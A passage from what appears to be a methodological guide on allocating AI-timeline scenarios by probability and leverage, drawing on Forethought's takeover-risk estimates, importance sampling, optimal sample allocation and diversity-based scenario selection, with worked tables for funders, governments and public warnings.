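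The brevity left gaps, and one commenter asked why Plan S omitted efforts to enhance human intelligence, which the commenter considered the main thing people could do with the extra time. One of the team replied that the mini-scenarios were less detailed in general, and that he thought enhancement less important than its supporters did. The two then disagreed about how many people would use it and whether it could happen within 30 years. The brief version was enough to start this debate, but a full scenario would have needed to describe what people did with the 25 years.

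There are still reasons to write more than one short-timeline story. Early futures can differ in who controls the leading AI, whether governments intervene and whether the systems pursue the goals their developers intended, and a single story can show only one combination of these. Stories also become outdated quickly, and if AI arrives early there may be no time to replace one that has failed. These are reasons to vary the actors and decisions across short scenarios; another story with the same companies, the same race and an arrival six months later would add very little.

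## How many branches should each timeline get once leverage is counted?

An author who counts leverage has to decide how much each timeline has, then convert that into a whole number of branches for each. The most detailed published estimates are in Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill's January 2026 note from Forethought. They consider the good that people could do if AI research were automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is.

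### Two ways to improve the future

Taylor and MacAskill rate how good a future is from 0, for an AI takeover, to 1, for the best achievable future. They separate two kinds of work. The first reduces the risk of an AI takeover, and its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The second makes a future without a takeover better, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

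Preventing a takeover achieves less if the world then falls under a dictator than if it flourishes, but people who argue about timelines often compare only the reductions in risk. Taylor values a future without a takeover at 0.21 if automation comes by 2027 and at 0.27 if it comes by 2035. Removing one percentage point of takeover risk is therefore worth 0.0021 in the early case and 0.0027 in the middle one.

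| Work | Where Forethought expects most leverage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direct work against takeover | Early in the next 2 to 10 years | Skilled people can start at once |
| Funding work against takeover | Later in the same period, near 2035 | Large sums take time to spend well |
| Improving a future without takeover | After more than 10 years | The world is more likely to avoid takeover |

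The advice on direct work applies to researchers and policymakers who already know the field. On a short timeline, these people would be scarcer than money, and funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in time. A longer timeline would let funders expand gradually. It would also make a slower takeoff more likely, which might give funders a long period in which to pay for safety research by human-level AIs under human control.

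Taylor and MacAskill expect takeover to be less likely on long timelines because society will have had more time to prepare. A slower takeoff would also leave more time to use weaker, trusted AI to check stronger AI. However, today's AI learns from human writing, which may make human values unusually easy to instil, and whatever replaces it by 2045 may not have that advantage. Taylor and MacAskill couldn't tell whether people could improve the future more on long timelines or short ones. Researchers would understand the problems better by 2045 but would probably have less influence over the leading project.

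### Where the estimates come from

Each value is the product of four probabilities, all conditional on AI not taking over. Each probability is also conditional on the world avoiding the problems in the rows above it.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
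| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Value recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

"Extreme concentration" means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Values are "good enough" if careful reflection would lead the people who hold them to a nearly ideal future. The fourth row covers cases where people fix their values too early, and cases where groups with different values fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all.

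On Taylor's estimates, the ratio is 1.29 (0.27 divided by 0.21), so someone should aim at 2027 instead of 2035 only if they can reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in the 2027 case. On MacAskill's estimates, the threshold is 54%. Neither threshold accounts for how likely each date is. If automation has a 30% chance of coming around 2027 and a 40% chance around 2035, the thresholds rise to 71% and 106%.

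Two of the printed values don't match their factors. Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, but Forethought printed 0.14. MacAskill's multiply to 0.042, but it printed 0.043. The 2035 future is worth 93% more than the 2045 one using Taylor's printed values, but about 75% more using the factors. With the corrected values, 2035 still ranks first for both authors, followed by 2027 and then 2045.

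It matters more where the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from. Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main thing that lowers the value of short timelines. Yet the first two rows together make 2035 only 4% better than 2027 for Taylor and 6% better for MacAskill, and the rest of the advantage comes from the last two rows. Taylor describes the numbers in both as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is "particularly un-confident" about the fourth. (Concentration of power does also affect the third row, since the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them have good enough values.)

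The two authors say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They began by expecting longer timelines to lead to better futures, because short ones seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds mainly because they hadn't appreciated how much likelier China becomes, as timelines lengthen, to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Taylor puts that chance at 10% for 2027, 30% for 2035 and 50% for 2045. Both authors consider the method more important than the numbers, and a scenario author can use it with other numbers.

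### A weight for each timeline

If a set's readers want to prevent a takeover, each timeline's weight is:

weight = probability × reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover

The author then scales the weights so they add up to 100%. Suppose the three dates have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. The table uses Taylor's values, with 0.157 for 2045, except where noted.

| Assumption | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
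|---|---|---|---|
| Probability alone | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Equal risk reduction at all three dates | 29% | 50% | 22% |
| Risk reduction in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0.5 | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| The same ratio, with MacAskill's values | 44% | 45% | 11% |
| The same ratio, with equal values | 52% | 35% | 13% |

Changing the assumption about risk reduction moves the weight of 2027 by 20 percentage points, from 29% to 49%, while changing the assumption about how good the future would be moves it by at most 8. An author with limited time should therefore work on the risk reduction assumption, which is also easier to discuss with people who don't share Forethought's ideas about an ideal future.

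The probabilities and the ratio are invented, and the 2027 date is nearly obsolete. By December 2026, it left little more than a year for any effort to work. An author starting now should replace 2027 with a later year and re-estimate the leverage for that case.

For work on improving a future without takeover, the weight is instead probability × possible improvement × chance of avoiding takeover. If that chance is 70%, 85% and 90% for the three dates and the possible improvement is the same for each, the weights are 26%, 41% and 33%. The 2045 case gets a third of the weight, compared with 9% when early work against takeover has twice the effect. Two funders with identical forecasts could therefore reasonably want very different sets of scenarios if one focuses on preventing takeover and the other on improving a future without it.

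Delaney finds the reasons to act on short timelines slightly stronger, and so suggests that an author with room for only one date focus on roughly the 30th percentile of the forecast. In the lognormal forecast used earlier, this moves the date from 4 years away to about 2.4.

### Oversampling, and restoring the probabilities

Statisticians also have to give unlikely but important cases extra attention without forgetting how unlikely they are. They use importance sampling, which the Stanford statistician Art Owen (2018) explains in *Monte Carlo*. Applying it and the other sampling methods below to AI timelines is this reference's own idea.

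Owen estimated the chance that a software project with ten tasks, which should take 15 days if everything goes to plan, would take more than 70 days. This happened only twice in 10,000 ordinary simulations, too few for a reliable estimate. Owen therefore made four critical tasks take four times as long on average, so that long delays became common, and corrected for this by weighting each simulated project by its true probability divided by the probability of drawing it. The resulting estimate was about 3 in 100,000, with a variance roughly 1,200 times smaller than ordinary simulation would have given.

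The best sampling shares are proportional to probability multiplied by the size of the effect. Leverage weighting follows the same rule, but the results then have to be reweighted to match the probabilities. Suppose a ministry tests a policy on a large collection of stories divided 49:42:9 among the three dates, and the policy fails in every 2027 story and works in all the others. Counting stories gives a failure rate of 49%. The ministry has to multiply the 2027 share by 30/49 to recover the true figure of 30%. Each 2045 story should be weighted up, to count as more than three stories.

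Readers are unlikely to make such corrections themselves. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue that people have good reason to think about extreme outcomes more often than they occur. Someone deciding whether to ride a motorcycle without a helmet might face a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. If they imagined outcomes only as often as they happen, they would need to imagine almost 700,000 to have an even chance of thinking of the disaster. But Lieder and colleagues also report that people overestimate the frequency of extreme events, and that the error grows with how extreme an event seems. A set with three stories of early catastrophe could likewise lead readers to overestimate its likelihood, so the author should state the probability that each story represents.

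Oversampling can also go badly wrong. When Owen first tried stretching all ten tasks instead of the critical four, a single simulation carried 43% of the total weight, and 10,000 runs were about as informative as five. A scenario author makes a similar mistake by writing so many early stories that a single late one has to represent a third or more of the probability.

One way to protect against wrong leverage estimates is a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of the samples from the original probabilities. Owen mentions shares of a tenth or a half. Reserving half in the example changes the division from 49 : 42 : 9 to about 39 : 41 : 20. No story then has to count more than twice, however wrong the leverage estimates are. Reserving half seems sensible because those estimates are mostly guesses.

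Importance sampling gets its accuracy from thousands of random draws, so five stories chosen by hand can't estimate anything that precisely. Only the method's rules for dividing attention and correcting the result apply to scenarios.

### From weights to whole stories

For a set of five stories, weights of 49%, 42% and 9% come to 2.4, 2.1 and 0.5 stories. Survey statisticians dividing a small sample among groups usually consider how much the members of each group differ. A large group of identical people needs only one interview. Neyman allocation, named after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, therefore gives each group a share of the sample proportional to its size times the standard deviation within it.

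The formula almost never gives whole numbers, and ordinary rounding can waste part of the sample. In *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation under Stratification* (Wright, 2014), a sample of ten has to cover three groups. Neyman's formula gives 4.70, 3.66 and 1.64. Rounding produces 5, 4 and 1, but 4, 4 and 2 gives a variance about 2.5% lower. Wright, a statistician at the US Census Bureau, finds the best division by giving each group one unit and then awarding the rest one at a time. Each goes to the group with the highest priority:

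priority = size × standard deviation ÷ √(k × (k + 1))

Here k is the number of units the group already has. The United States uses a closely related procedure to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states.

For scenarios, the leverage weight can stand in for size and "variety" for the standard deviation. Variety means how much the futures within a timeline differ in ways that matter to the reader. If all three dates have equal variety, the weights of 49%, 42% and 9% produce two stories for 2027, two for 2035 and one for 2045. After each date gets one story, the fourth goes to 2027, with a priority of 35. The fifth goes to 2035, whose priority of 30 is higher than the 20 for a third 2027 story.

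Accounting for variety usually shifts stories towards later dates, as explained earlier. Suppose effort reduces risk equally at all three dates, so that the weights are 29%, 50% and 22%, and that variety is in the ratio 1:2:3. The three dates then get one, two and two stories. The early date gets only one, even though its weight is higher than 2045's, because one story covers most of the variation at that date.

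An author can apply the same procedure to the weights in tlevin's *Timelines to what?* (2026), the *Multiplier* post in which leverage raised the share of the years before 2029 from 15% to 44% and cut the share of the years after 2036 from 40% to 13%. Suppose the author has five stories and gives one to each of the post's four periods. The fifth story goes to the years after 2036 if leverage is ignored, and to the years before 2029 if it is counted. The two sets differ by only one story, even though the weights change a lot. With so few stories, small errors in the weights often make no difference to the set.

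### Choosing for vulnerability and diversity

An author who distrusts both the probabilities and the leverage estimates can choose branches without either. In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) combined two existing ways of choosing from the many scenarios that a computer model can generate. One picks scenarios that expose weaknesses in a proposed policy, and the other picks those that cover the widest range of futures. They tried the combined method on plans for climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins.

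Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, applied the method to an invented town that has to decide how much pollution to release into a lake each year. They first kept only the scenarios in which every outcome fell in the worse half of its range. They then searched for the subset with the greatest diversity, measured as:

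diversity = (1 − w) × smallest distance between any two scenarios + w × average distance

The number w sets how much the average counts. Policies designed for the chosen scenarios held up better across other futures than policies designed for one reference scenario, and they offered a wider choice of trade-offs.

An example with arrival dates shows why the formula includes the smallest distance. The sets {2028, 2029, 2045} and {2028, 2035, 2045} have the same average distance, 11.3 years, because the average for three dates depends only on the first and last. The smallest distance is 1 year in the first set and 7 in the second. With w = 0.5, the first set scores 6.2 and the second 9.2, so the formula ranks the set with two nearly identical stories lower. Years are a crude measure. Eker and Kwakkel used outcomes instead, which for AI could include unemployment, who controls the leading systems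 and how many attacks succeed.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) takes diversity further by describing software that writes one scenario for every distinct outcome it can reach within a limited number of events, without ranking any by likelihood. One test covered six countries as they stood in January 2021, with a limit of five events. Six countries form 15 pairs, so 32,768 combinations of wars are possible. The software reached eight outcomes, which between them included all three wars that broke out among the countries in the next five years. A companion study of shipping routes missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

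Software of this kind can find a plateau only if somebody has included the event "progress stops" in the model. People have long been tempted to leave out quiet futures. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate their method with a simplified version of Shell's planning before the 1973 oil embargo. They combine two questions, whether the oil cartel holds together and whether the region stays at peace, to get four outcomes, then develop two and set aside the other two as less insightful. One of the outcomes they set aside is a united cartel in a peaceful region, which Shell's own "surprise-free" scenario had projected.

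Diversity doesn't determine how many stories to write, either. Carlsen and Talebian, who assessed the diversity of existing scenario sets, found that a larger set may cover more futures but may also include redundant scenarios.

### What does a plateau get?

If only takeover risk counts, a plateau gets no branches. AI that never becomes capable of taking over leaves no takeover risk to reduce, so the plateau's weight is zero whether its probability is 3% or 30%. Importance sampling allows this because it needs samples only where probability multiplied by effect is above zero. Owen adds that a sample meant to answer every possible question needs a positive share wherever the probability is positive. By that standard, a set of scenarios for general use must include the plateau.

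Other harms give a plateau some weight. According to Forethought, on longer timelines AI at roughly today's level spreads through the economy for years before anything much stronger arrives. Governments might use it to make better decisions, and rival groups to reach agreements. But propagandists could use it to flood the public with false stories, and it could help more people learn to make biological weapons, though defences might improve too. Taylor and MacAskill weakly expect the benefits to outweigh the harms. In a plateau this period has no end, so helping it go well could matter more than on any of the three timelines they studied.

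They also suspect that the years before superintelligence carry an unusually high annual risk of engineered pandemics and war between great powers, which superintelligence might reduce. The chance of avoiding such catastrophes is lower in the 2045 case than in the 2027 case, by two percentage points on Taylor's estimates and three on MacAskill's. If the same trend continued through twenty more years of plateau, the chance would fall by roughly another two or three points. Work on vaccines and diplomacy could prevent some of that drop.

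The cost of needless restrictions also counts. Suppose a government introduces strict controls that cost 0.1% of the country's annual output, which is reasonable while a takeover remains possible. If AI then stops improving for good, twenty years of controls cost 2% of one year's output and prevent no takeover. After reading a plateau story, legislators might make the controls expire after five years unless renewed, which could save three-quarters of that sum. They might also learn from the story that some controls, such as those on biological weapons, are still worth keeping.

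In a set of five scenarios, ordinary rounding gives a timeline its first scenario once it has 10% of the total weight. A plateau with a 10% probability reaches that threshold if preparation does as much good there as it does on average in the other timelines. At 20% probability, preparation needs to do only 44% as much good, but at 3% it needs to do 3.6 times as much. Selecting scenarios for vulnerability and diversity favors a plateau more, because a plateau is very different from every arrival scenario and can break policies that the others can't.

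### Five stories for three purposes

The next table lists four futures (early, middle and late arrival, and a plateau) and gives each an invented probability and degree of variety. "Gain" is a score for how much preparation helps if that future comes true, on a separate scale for each reader.

| | Early | Middle | Late | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 27% | 36% | 27% | 10% |
| Variety | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
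| Gain for a safety funder | 21 | 27 | 8 | 0 |
| Gain for a government | 15 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Gain for a public warning | 40 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The funder's scores are Taylor's values multiplied by 100, with half as much risk reduction for late arrival. The government can't do much about early arrival but has laws and services to protect in every future. The warning aims to make people act soon, so it achieves little on distant dates. Multiplying the three factors and applying Wright's procedure, with at least one story for every future that has any gain, gives these sets:

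| | Early | Middle | Late | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety funder | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Government | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Public warning | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The funder's three middle stories should differ in ways that affect grants, such as whether today's leading companies are still ahead, whether China leads, and whether AI researchers are available to hire. A research team that could reduce twice as much risk in the early period as in the middle one would move one of these stories to the early date, leaving two early stories, two middle ones and one late one.

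By weight alone, the plateau would get less than half a story, so the government has a plateau story only because of the minimum of one per timeline. That minimum is justified if at least one important policy fails in a plateau and in no other branch, so officials should name that policy before they commission the story. If they can't, the fifth story could go to late arrival, where the country's position may vary most.

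The public warning needs the most care with probabilities. Three of its five stories describe early arrival, which has a 27% chance, so each stands for 9%. The single middle story stands for 36%, and it keeps the warning useful if the early date passes without incident. Late arrival gets a story only because of the minimum, and a campaign with a small budget could drop it. None of the stories describes a plateau, so the campaign should still tell readers that there is a 10% chance of one.
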